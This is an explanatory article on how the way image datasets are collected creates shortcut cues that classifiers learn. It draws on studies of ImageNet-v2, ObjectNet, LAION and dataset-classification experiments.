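# How the collection of training images shapes what a vision model learns, and why it can ignore small but relevant details

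## What an image classifier learns from, and what a shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". To build one, engineers collect photographs, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts a neural network (a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) until its outputs match the labels. What the network learns therefore depends on which photographs they collected. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, grass predicts the label about as well as the cow does, and nothing in the procedure specifies that the label refers to the cow. For the same reason, a classifier meant to tell doctors from nurses can rely on the face and hair and ignore a small detail like the stethoscope.

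### Training and the held-out test

For each training image the network computes one score per label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A loss function then measures how far those probabilities lie from the right answer. The usual choice, cross-entropy, takes the probability p that the network gave to the correct label and returns −log p (the natural logarithm). For a photograph of a cow, a probability of 0.9 on "cow" costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training lowers the average of this cost over all n images:

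average loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

An optimiser works out which way to change each weight to reduce the loss on a handful of images, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss formula has no term for which part of the image produced the probability, so for the same probability, the loss is the same whether the model recognises a cow by its horns or by its pasture.

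A large enough network can memorise its training images, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will classify new images correctly. Engineers therefore keep back a random share of the photographs, called the held-out test set, and measure accuracy on those. This detects memorisation but not reliance on a pattern that runs through the whole collection, because a random split puts the same pattern in both parts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. The shuffling removed the evidence of which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

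### Two kinds of network

A convolutional network starts with filters, small grids of weights that are often three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, and the sums from all positions form a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that the network progresses in this way from detecting edges to detecting faces and whole objects.

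Between these layers, many networks shrink the maps by pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its maximum or mean. Halving the width and height five times turns a 224 by 224 grid into a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell represents a block of at least 32 by 32 pixels. A common design then averages the 49 cells into a single list of numbers, and the last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

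The second design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of patches as N = HW/P², where H and W are the image's height and width and P is the side of a patch, all in pixels. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches therefore has 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and passes the tokens through layers in which every token can draw on every other. A detail that covers half a percent of the image fills about one of the 196 patches.

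Convolutional filters are designed to process neighbouring pixels together. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training images, so it depends more on those images and needs more of them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on mid-sized collections, but matched or outperformed them after training on 14 to 300 million images.

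### Core cues and shortcuts

A core cue is the part or property of an image that makes the label true. A shortcut, or spurious cue, predicts the label in the training images without making it true. *DDB* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For the label "blond", hair colour is the core cue. Most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so a classifier can also use gender and hair length to predict the label. Such patterns come from dataset bias, a systematic difference between the collection and the scenes the model will be used on. This bias arises from how people gathered, framed, filtered or labelled the images.

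The standard source for the general idea of shortcut learning is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). They brought together failures that researchers had described under separate names, including dataset bias, and pointed to older, related examples in psychology. In one anecdote from a colleague, rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on a held-out test drawn from the same source, but fails on images that differ in some systematic way. Much of the later literature also uses the word for the cue that the rule relies on. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, with "spurious" tending to suggest a badly built dataset and "shortcut"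 a cue that a model picks up easily.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the point with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and label, which showed that it had learned to go by position. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design works against using location. The shortcuts available to a model therefore depend on the network as well as the pictures, though no design prevents all of them.

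Making models larger does not seem to solve the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 spurious patterns in realistic questions about images and tested 15 large models on them. Even the best models at the time frequently relied on these patterns.

### Cows and camels, with invented numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment with cows photographed in green pastures and camels in deserts. The numbers below are invented to make the example concrete. A collection holds 1,000 training photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and the background alone gives the right label in 95% of them.

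| Invented training set | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 | 25 |
| Camel | 25 | 475 |

The 25 cows on sand and the 25 camels on grass are conflict images, in which the shortcut points to one label and the core cue to the other. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the term "bias-conflicting examples" for such images. They are the only images in the set that penalise a model for relying on the background.

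Suppose a model uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The held-out test set comes from the same collection, so it has the same proportions of cows and camels on each background, and the model scores 95%. On photographs where half of the cows and half of the camels stand on grass, the background doesn't indicate the animal, and the score drops to 50%, the same as random guessing.

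The 95% gave no warning of this, and a little algebra shows why. Write a for the model's accuracy on ordinary images and c for its accuracy on conflict images. The held-out score is

0.95a + 0.05c

The model that relies on the background gets every ordinary image right (a = 1) and every conflict image wrong (c = 0), so its held-out score is 0.95. Another model might get every conflict image right but miss a few ordinary ones for unrelated reasons, such as blur, so that c = 1 and a = 0.947. Its held-out score is also 0.95. On the balanced photographs, where ordinary and conflict images each make up half, the first model scores 50% and the second about 97%. The held-out score alone therefore can't determine both a and c. To find c, someone has to collect or build conflict images and count the errors on them separately.

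Training favours using the animal over the background, because only the animal predicts the label perfectly, but it does so less than one might expect. A model that guesses has an average loss of 0.69. If it uses only the background and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the matching label, the loss falls to 0.20. The background alone therefore provides about 71% of the possible improvement, and about three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 conflict images. If the background had matched the label every time, no photograph in the set would have favoured using the animal over the background.

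*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a real but less clear-cut example, in which a recognition system correctly finds and labels cows on alpine pastures but misses or mislabels cows on a beach. These images illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

Researchers disagree about how much this implies for testing in general. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) conclude that held-out test sets cannot rule out learned shortcuts, and that evaluating models with them has little statistical foundation. The algebra supports the first claim, but the second is stronger than the example justifies. A held-out score is still a fair estimate of performance on future photographs gathered in the same way, though it may not hold for others.

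The collection alone does not determine which rule a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations. In one, the shortcut carries information that the rest of the image lacks, so the best possible held-out score requires using it. In the other, several rules tie on the held-out test, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. To demonstrate the second, they trained networks identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. The networks had matching scores on held-out images but different scores on tests that probed specific weaknesses. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two classifiers both reached strong accuracy on a task about glasses but relied on different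 features and quite distinct spurious patterns.

### Four meanings of "the model ignores a detail"

People say a model "ignores" a stethoscope or a road sign when its answer is the same as it would be without the object. At least four different faults fit this description, and they need different fixes.

The detail may be lost before it reaches the network, because classifiers usually shrink photographs to a fixed size first. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the tube of a stethoscope is 30 pixels thick, shrinking the photograph to a width of 224 pixels leaves the tube less than two pixels thick and removes its texture and most of its shape. This loss can be checked by looking at the shrunken image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), which studies vision-language models (models that take an image and text together), also lists low resolution as a cause of failure, separate from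 later causes such as a tendency to give the answer that the wording makes likely.

If the detail survives the shrinking, it may still be *never learned*, meaning that training produced no internal numbers that track it. Or it may be *represented but unused*, meaning that those numbers exist but the last layer gives them too little weight. These two cases look identical from the network's outputs, so researchers separate them by freezing the network and training a new linear classifier to predict the core cue from the numbers that feed the last layer.

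Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks learn relevant features without using them more often than earlier work had suggested. They trained a convolutional network to sort waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures whose background matched the bird 95% of the time. On the worst combination of bird and background, it scored 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network could therefore recognise the birds, though it may have already learned about them from ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for its initial training.

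A second experiment answers part of that objection. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as the shortcut, and a harder image in the bottom half, as the core cue. When the shortcut always matched the label in training, the network scored 0% on its worst group of conflict images. A linear classifier could still recover the core cue with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It could not recover the cue well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, so in that case the network came close to never learning it.

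Theory allows for both outcomes. *Freeze then Train* (2022) concludes that ordinary training picks up the core cue only if that cue leaves much less of the label unexplained than the shortcut does, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) adds that models learn the shortcut faster in any case. If a model has learned the core cue but doesn't use it, retraining the last layer on balanced images can repair this with little computation, though perhaps not fully. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried this on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can raise the worst group's accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to shortcuts. Vision-language models may also fail to use information they have encoded. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research in which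 the image encoder performs adequately and the failure appears to start in the part that produces the text.

Finally, the detail may be *used but misread*. The network responds to the tube around the neck as if it were a lanyard. Erasing the tube would then change the output, whereas in the other three cases it should change little or nothing, provided the erasure leaves no visible smudge. This kind of confusion is easy to mistake for a shortcut. In fine-grained tasks such as distinguishing dog breeds, *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* attributes many of the errors of weak classifiers to insufficient learning or to mixing up similar classes. A wrong answer about a small detail is therefore not by itself evidence that the model ignored it.

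## How gathering photographs builds regularities into a dataset

In the example of cows and camels, the background matched the label in an invented 95% of the photographs. In a real collection, that figure depends on the decisions of photographers, annotators and programmers, and on how search engines select images. Most of these influences shaped two well-known collections, ImageNet and LAION-400M. ImageNet dates from the late 2000s, and its most used version sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its makers gathered candidate images from search engines, including the one on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid people to check them. LAION-400M holds 400 million images from web pages, each with its accompanying text, and its makers used a model to check them.

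### What people photograph

People post photographs that they want others to see. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that this makes unusual backgrounds, odd angles, partly hidden objects and some kinds of lighting less common. Hardly anyone posts a picture of a chair lying on its side in a washroom. The result is *capture bias*, a systematic pattern in photographers' choices, including position, lighting, background and camera settings. ImageNet tends to show chairs from a few viewpoints and in typical surroundings.

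A photograph of an object usually includes its surroundings. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues give the example of microwaves in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. Most photographs of microwaves show a kitchen, so many of them also show a refrigerator, a sink or an oven. A classifier trained on them may miss a microwave outdoors, or report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave. Such errors result from *co-occurrence bias*, in which two things appear together more often in the training photographs than in the scenes where the model is used.

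Most microwaves are in kitchens, so part of this pattern comes from the world and not from the photographers. The photographers' influence is clearer with skis, which spend most of the year in cupboards and shop racks, where few people photograph them. In COCO-Stuff, a collection in which each image can have several labels, Singh and colleagues counted 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 without, so a person appears in 98.7% of the ski photographs.

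To find the pairs of objects with the strongest bias, Singh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and compared its outputs with and without the companion object:

bias(ski, person) = (average probability of "ski" in images of skis with a person) ÷ (average probability of "ski" in images of skis without a person)

If the two averages were 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio would be 4. A high ratio suggests that the classifier uses the person to recognise the skis, but other differences between the two groups of images can raise it too. Singh and colleagues noticed that skateboards without a person appear from more varied angles than skateboards with one. Skateboards without a person may therefore be harder to recognise even for a classifier that doesn't use people as a cue.

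Barbu and colleagues tried to remove the effect of photographers' habits by telling people what to photograph and how. They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to take pictures in their own homes. A program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera viewpoints and one of 50 object rotations. The worker's phone then showed a box turning into the required pose, and the worker lined the object up with it. The instructions almost never included a picture of the object, because a picture might have steered workers towards one kind of chair or teapot. The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the 50,000 that passed the checks make up ObjectNet, which covers 313 kinds of household object and is used only as a test set.

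Barbu and colleagues took six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, and tested them on the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Performance dropped by 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet. They attribute the drop to ObjectNet's random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and report that each lowered performance. Some extra training on ObjectNet images raised the scores only slightly. It should have fixed most of the problem if the main cause were a general difference in appearance between phone pictures from people's homes and Flickr pictures.

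The design doesn't remove every regularity. The objects had to be movable, safe and neither very large nor very small. Some kinds of object tend to have particular colours. Some are also hard to balance in odd poses, so the rotation still depends partly on the kind of object.

Other researchers objected to the test itself. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for giving the networks whole cluttered scenes instead of isolating the object first. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that the drop may arise only because ImageNet models learned from pictures of individual objects. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, and many of the backgrounds as fairly uncluttered, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. If a network answers "table" for a picture of a teapot on a table, the test counts an error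 even though the picture contains a table. But if the network fails because its training photographs rarely showed a teapot among other things, the cause is again how people framed those photographs.

### The search query

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and gives each group a short definition. ImageNet's makers sent several queries to Flickr for each category. This step introduces *selection bias*, which means that some images of a thing are more likely to enter the collection than others. For example, the makers searched in the late 2000s, so the category "cell phone" contains phones of that time. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, the top search results are also the easiest to collect but may not represent the whole category.

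LAION takes its images from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, rather than starting from a list of categories. The text that came with each image serves as its label. This makes *label bias* more likely, meaning a systematic mismatch between an image's label and what the image shows. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) found an example when they searched LAION for ImageNet's categories. WordNet lists "puma" as another word for cougar, but on the web "puma" usually means the brand, so searching for cougars with that word alone would probably return pictures related to the brand. Shirali and Hardt therefore also checked that the whole text was close in meaning to WordNet's definition.

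### The annotator's yes or no

Image searches return many wrong results, so ImageNet's makers showed the results to Mechanical Turk workers and kept the images that a convincing majority selected. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its category. A low selection frequency may mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right but the object is hard to recognise. The vote therefore removes mislabelled photographs, but also some correctly labelled ones that are unusual or unclear.

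In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to find out whether years of competition on the same test images had inflated the scores. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in a similar period. They then showed workers grids of 48 candidates with a definition of the category, and at least ten workers judged each image. They drew ten images per category, matching how often workers selected them to how often workers selected the original test images. The resulting 10,000 photographs are known as ImageNet-v2.

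Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test images. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for only about one point in either direction. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the better networks lost slightly less. If researchers had gradually tuned their networks to the old test images, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were harder.

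They then built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, with stricter requirements for the workers' votes:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

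All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, but accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. This is about the same as the difference between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

The first row is puzzling because the original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 of the new ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had gone wrong, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image.

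An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose every image is either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would select it, or doubtful, meaning 50% would. Workers have already voted on ImageNet's images, so 80% of them are clear, compared with 30% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates. By Bayes' rule, among images that exactly seven out of ten workers selected, about 66% of those from ImageNet are clear, but only 17% of those from Flickr. The true selection frequencies average 0.76 for the ImageNet images and 0.57 for the Flickr images, although the measured value is 0.7 for both. Matching on the measured value therefore makes the new test set's images less recognisable than ImageNet's.

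Larger numbers of votes reduce the problem. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the new test set is a mixture of images as recognisable as ImageNet's and images as recognisable as the unfiltered candidates. With n workers per image, ImageNet's share of the mixture is

n / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. With α = β = 2, the share is 71% for 10 workers and 91% for 40, and it never quite reaches 100%.

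Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image, with old and new test images mixed together in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, so the new images were less recognisable. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. That estimate depends on a statistical model of the votes, but a second method with different assumptions gave a similar figure of 4.6 points. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original votes per image, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

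Most of the drop therefore comes from how readily people recognise the images. Neither study establishes which visible properties make the difference, but Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses and photo filters as possible causes.

Scores on ImageNet-v2 have risen since then. *TuringViT* (2026) reports 74.7% to 78.0% for recent models that match photographs to written category names without being trained on ImageNet's own labels. The improvement doesn't carry over evenly to photographs gathered in other ways. TuringViT's gains are especially clear on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, but TuringViT-24L does worse than Google's SigLIP2-L on ObjectNet.

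### A model in place of the annotator

LAION's makers had too many images for people to check, so they used CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, a and b, which are similar if the text fits the image. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

CLIP converts an image and its text into two lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of the lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION-400M excludes every pair that scores below 0.3, which favours images whose text describes something CLIP can already recognise. If CLIP tends to miss small objects, the filter probably also removes some pictures whose text mentions one, though this is inferred from how the filter works, not measured.

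Shirali and Hardt used LAION to find out how ImageNet would have looked if its makers had selected images by their text alone. They chose images whose text contained a category's name and was close in meaning to its definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 categories. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2% between the two datasets, which suggests that LAIONet's images aren't harder in general, though CLIP may have an advantage on them because its text and image parts were trained together.

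The difference seems to lie in variety. In almost two thirds of the categories, LAIONet's images resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's did, and the networks tended to do worse where this difference was larger. Shirali and Hardt explain it by what the selector can see. A caption such as "my dog at the beach" leaves open the dog's pose, its size in the picture and the light, so someone who selects by caption can't favour a particular pose. An annotator who sees the photograph can. In symbols, if selection S depends only on the text T, then for an image X

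p(X | T, S) = p(X | T)

which means that for a given text, being selected makes no particular kind of image more likely. In ImageNet the annotators saw the images, so this equation need not hold.

Two further comparisons support the explanation. The loosest version of ImageNet-v2, in which workers disagreed most, was about as varied as LAIONet, and the stricter versions were closer to ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt also took the original Flickr texts, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet, and looked for LAION images with nearly the same text. These LAION images were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the categories. If images had been selected for ImageNet by their text alone, the two sets should have been about equally varied.

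The recovered texts may be incomplete, however, and many had no close match in LAION. Flickr's search engine may also have used visual features, so the annotators might not be responsible for the whole effect. Selection for LAIONet also depended partly on the images, because CLIP's score for each pair depends on the image. The comparison therefore shows the effect of weakening the image's influence on selection, and removing it completely might make a larger difference.

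### Cropping and resizing

The last step is in the code that loads the images. A common procedure for testing shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. For a photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, this keeps about 57% of the area. This works well when photographers put the object in the middle, but it can remove details near the edge before the network receives the image.

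Many programmers train on random crops that cover 8% to 100% of each photograph. This gives the network more varied images and makes it less dependent on where the object is. But some crops of a cow in a pasture contain only grass, and they keep the label "cow". On those crops, the network can lower its loss only by associating grass with cows or by memorising the picture. Cropping can therefore strengthen a shortcut already in the photographs.

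### Whether more photographs would help

Collecting more photographs in the same way keeps the proportions the same. Ten times as many ski photographs from the same sources would include about 22,000 with a person and 290 without, so a person would still appear in 98.7% of them.

The same is true of measured accuracy. Suppose that a model is right on a share p of the photographs it will meet in use, and that each photograph it gets right is k times as likely to enter the test collection as one it gets wrong. Its expected accuracy on the collection is then

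kp / (kp + 1 − p)

This formula doesn't include the number of photographs. In the example of cows and camels, the model that used only the background was right on half of the balanced photographs, so p = 0.5. The collection had 19 ordinary images for every conflict image, so k = 19. The expected accuracy is 9.5 / 10, or 95%, whether the collection holds a thousand photographs or a billion. A larger collection reduces only the random error, which makes the misleading figure look more certain.

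Goldman and Tsotsos reach a more pessimistic conclusion from survey statistics. In their analysis, the error of an accuracy estimate depends on the correlation ρ between whether a photograph enters the sample and whether the model gets it right. For a sample of n photographs from a very large population of N,

expected squared error ≈ ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²

where σ² is at most 0.25. If ρ is 0.1 and the sample contains half of all the photographs that could occur, the expected squared error is 0.0025, the same as for a random sample of just 100. They conclude that dataset bias is unsolvable.

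The calculation shows that a large sample can be a poor one, but the conclusion is too strong. It assumes a correlation of 0.1, which is higher than a small sample from an enormous population can have. The more general limit on the error covers the worst possible collection, so it can't be used to estimate the error of a typical one.

The argument is also weaker for training than for testing. A large network can memorise 29 photographs of skis without people. With 29,000 of them, learning what skis look like may be an easier way to reduce the loss, even if those photographs are still only 1.3% of all the ski photographs. The available evidence suggests that such gains are small. Shirali and Hardt found that networks first trained on the full ImageNet, with about 22,000 categories, were only slightly more robust on LAIONet. Those networks were trained on more kinds of object as well as more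 images, so the number of images may not explain even that difference. Shirali and Hardt also cite a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues, which found that training set size did not explain CLIP's robustness and that more varied training images were the likely main cause.

Changing how people collect photographs can be much more efficient than collecting more in the same way. For example, someone could double the number of ski photographs that show no person by taking 29 pictures of skis in garages and shops. Adding that many with the original method would take about 2,200 more ski photographs.

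## What it shows that a network can tell datasets apart

If the way people collect photographs leaves patterns in a dataset, a network should be able to learn them. To test this, researchers mix images from several datasets, label each image with its dataset's name, and train a classifier to predict that label. If the datasets were random samples of the same scenes, no classifier could beat guessing on held-out images, which would be 33% accurate for three datasets of equal size. Researchers therefore usually treat accuracy above chance as a sign of dataset bias. They disagree about how much of this bias comes from what the photographs show and how much from traces of file processing.

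### Guessing the dataset, from 2011 to 2024

Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced the test in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 popular datasets and trained simple classifiers on summaries of each image, such as a 32 by 32 thumbnail. The best classifier identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

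Much of this success is unsurprising, because some datasets were meant to show street scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars alone, cut out of the images in five datasets. Accuracy was still 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars that were easiest to match to their dataset suggest why: Caltech-101 mostly had side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

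Later datasets were much larger and meant to be more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three of them: YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million images with text from the web) and DataComp (a billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl). They trained a convolutional network on a million images from each dataset, and it correctly classified 84.7% of held-out images by dataset. Twenty machine learning researchers tried the same task on 100 images each. They had unlimited time and could browse the labelled training images, but they averaged 45.4%.

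The result doesn't depend on those three datasets. Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a group of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The lowest figure, 62.8%, was for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl and both use CLIP to filter images, which probably makes them hard to tell apart. To check that the method doesn't produce differences where none exist, Liu and He also drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC. The network could memorise up to 10,000 training images from each, but it scored about 33% on new ones, no better than chance.

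A network with only about 7,000 weights, compared with 27 million in the main one, still reached 72.4%. Such a small network can learn little about what elephants or dining tables look like, so it probably relies on something simpler. To test whether traces of file compression or colour rounding explained the accuracy, Liu and He tried to disrupt them by distorting the colours, adding noise, blurring the images or shrinking them, and retrained the network each time. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. They concluded that the network must use more than such traces, but acknowledged that what it does use remains largely unclear.

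### Removing parts of the image

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out by converting every image to a reduced form and training a new classifier on that form alone. They used the same three datasets and a shorter training run.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 82.0% |
| Object outlines from a segmentation model | 73.2% |
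| Estimated distance of every pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Outlines from a simple edge detector | 71.0% |
| A map coloured by kind of object or surface | 69.8% |
| A paragraph-long caption written by a model | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9% |
| A new image generated from the one-sentence caption | 58.1% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
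| A list of the objects present | about 52% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

Each row shows how well a network can tell the datasets apart using only one kind of information. The figures can't be added up or treated as shares of the 82%, because the kinds of information overlap. The outline of a mountain range, for example, shows a shape but also reveals that the scene is outdoors.

The last row shows that the average colour of each image was enough for 48.5% accuracy, slightly above the mean score of the researchers who viewed whole images in Liu and He's study. YFCC's images tend to be darker than the others, and a person browsing examples may not notice this or think to use it. People's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on something they can't see.

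Zeng and colleagues also found differences that are easy to describe. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and more people in groups. DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds and the fewest kinds of object per image, possibly because its makers selected images that resembled ImageNet's.

### The resolution objection

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks recognise the datasets mostly by the original sizes of the images. Images about 100 pixels across are especially common in DataComp, while CC is the most common source of 640-pixel images. The network receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces of the original size. Enlarging a 100-pixel image blurs it, because software has to estimate the missing pixels from their neighbours, while an image shrunk from 640 pixels stays sharp. A network could learn to recognise such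 traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs to tell whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp. The networks scored 84% to 87%, and many of the images they misclassified had sizes common in more than one dataset. This is only a correlation, so Saleknia and Sabokrou ran further experiments.

They first generated textures that showed nothing recognisable, 1,000 at 100 by 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 by 640, and gave them to the trained networks. On average, the networks assigned 80% of the small textures to DataComp and 9% to CC, but 24% of the large textures to DataComp and 52% to CC.

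They also tried shrinking every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 by 224, so that the last resizing step was the same for all of them. With this resizing, accuracy was only 68% to 72%.

In a third experiment, they resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and back to its original size, then calculated the difference between the result and the original. These "residual images" were meant to isolate the distortions that resizing causes. Networks trained on them alone scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs.

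Finally, Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed replacing the classifier with a method that is not given the dataset names. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to produce similar lists of numbers for different crops and distortions of the same image. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and applied K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. They sorted the images into three groups and matched these to the three datasets in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, which was 47%. The same method recovered 82% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of images of ten kinds of object. They concluded that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier work had suggested.

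### How well the objection holds up

The textures are good evidence that image size affects the networks' answers, because the two sets differed in image size and contained no objects or scenes. But without objects or scenes, they don't show how much size matters when a network can also use the content of a real photograph. Images whose content suggests one dataset and whose size suggests another would be more informative. For example, someone could shrink outdoor photographs from YFCC to 100 pixels and count how many the network then assigned to DataComp.

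The experiment with residual images shows that an image's original size is a good clue to its dataset, but not that networks trained on ordinary images rely on size to the same extent. Shrinking a large photograph removes fine detail, such as edges and small print, so the residual image contains some of the photograph's content as well as the effects of resizing. That content may also help identify the dataset, since Zeng and colleagues reached 79.2% accuracy with images that kept only the fine detail. The procedure also makes the original size easier to detect than it is in an ordinary image. A 100-pixel image loses almost nothing when it is enlarged to 224 pixels and shrunk back, so its residual should be nearly blank, while a large photograph leaves a strong one.

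Two-step resizing lowered accuracy by 13 to 18 points, to about twice the accuracy of guessing. It removes small details from the scene as well as traces of the original size, so the drop has at least two possible causes. Saleknia and Sabokrou say that the procedure doesn't remove the traces entirely, so content may not explain all of the remaining accuracy.

Liu and He's network still reached 78.4% accuracy on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Even a 100-pixel original has to shrink to that size, so most of the blur that distinguishes small originals should disappear, though other traces might survive.

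The objection also does not easily explain why more training images help. In Liu and He's experiments, accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per dataset to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that a larger sample gives the network a better estimate of how common each size is. But by their analysis, 2,000 images are enough to estimate the frequencies of sizes in CC almost perfectly. More images might teach a network to detect size more accurately, but this is a different explanation from theirs.

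The main weakness of clustering is that it finds the largest differences among images, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets. Suppose two collections of hospital photographs each contain equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes, and stethoscopes appear in 90% of the photographs in one collection and 10% in the other, whatever the scene. K-means with two groups would probably separate indoor from outdoor scenes, so using those groups to tell the collections apart would be 50% accurate, the same as guessing. A classifier based on whether a stethoscope is present would be 90% accurate.

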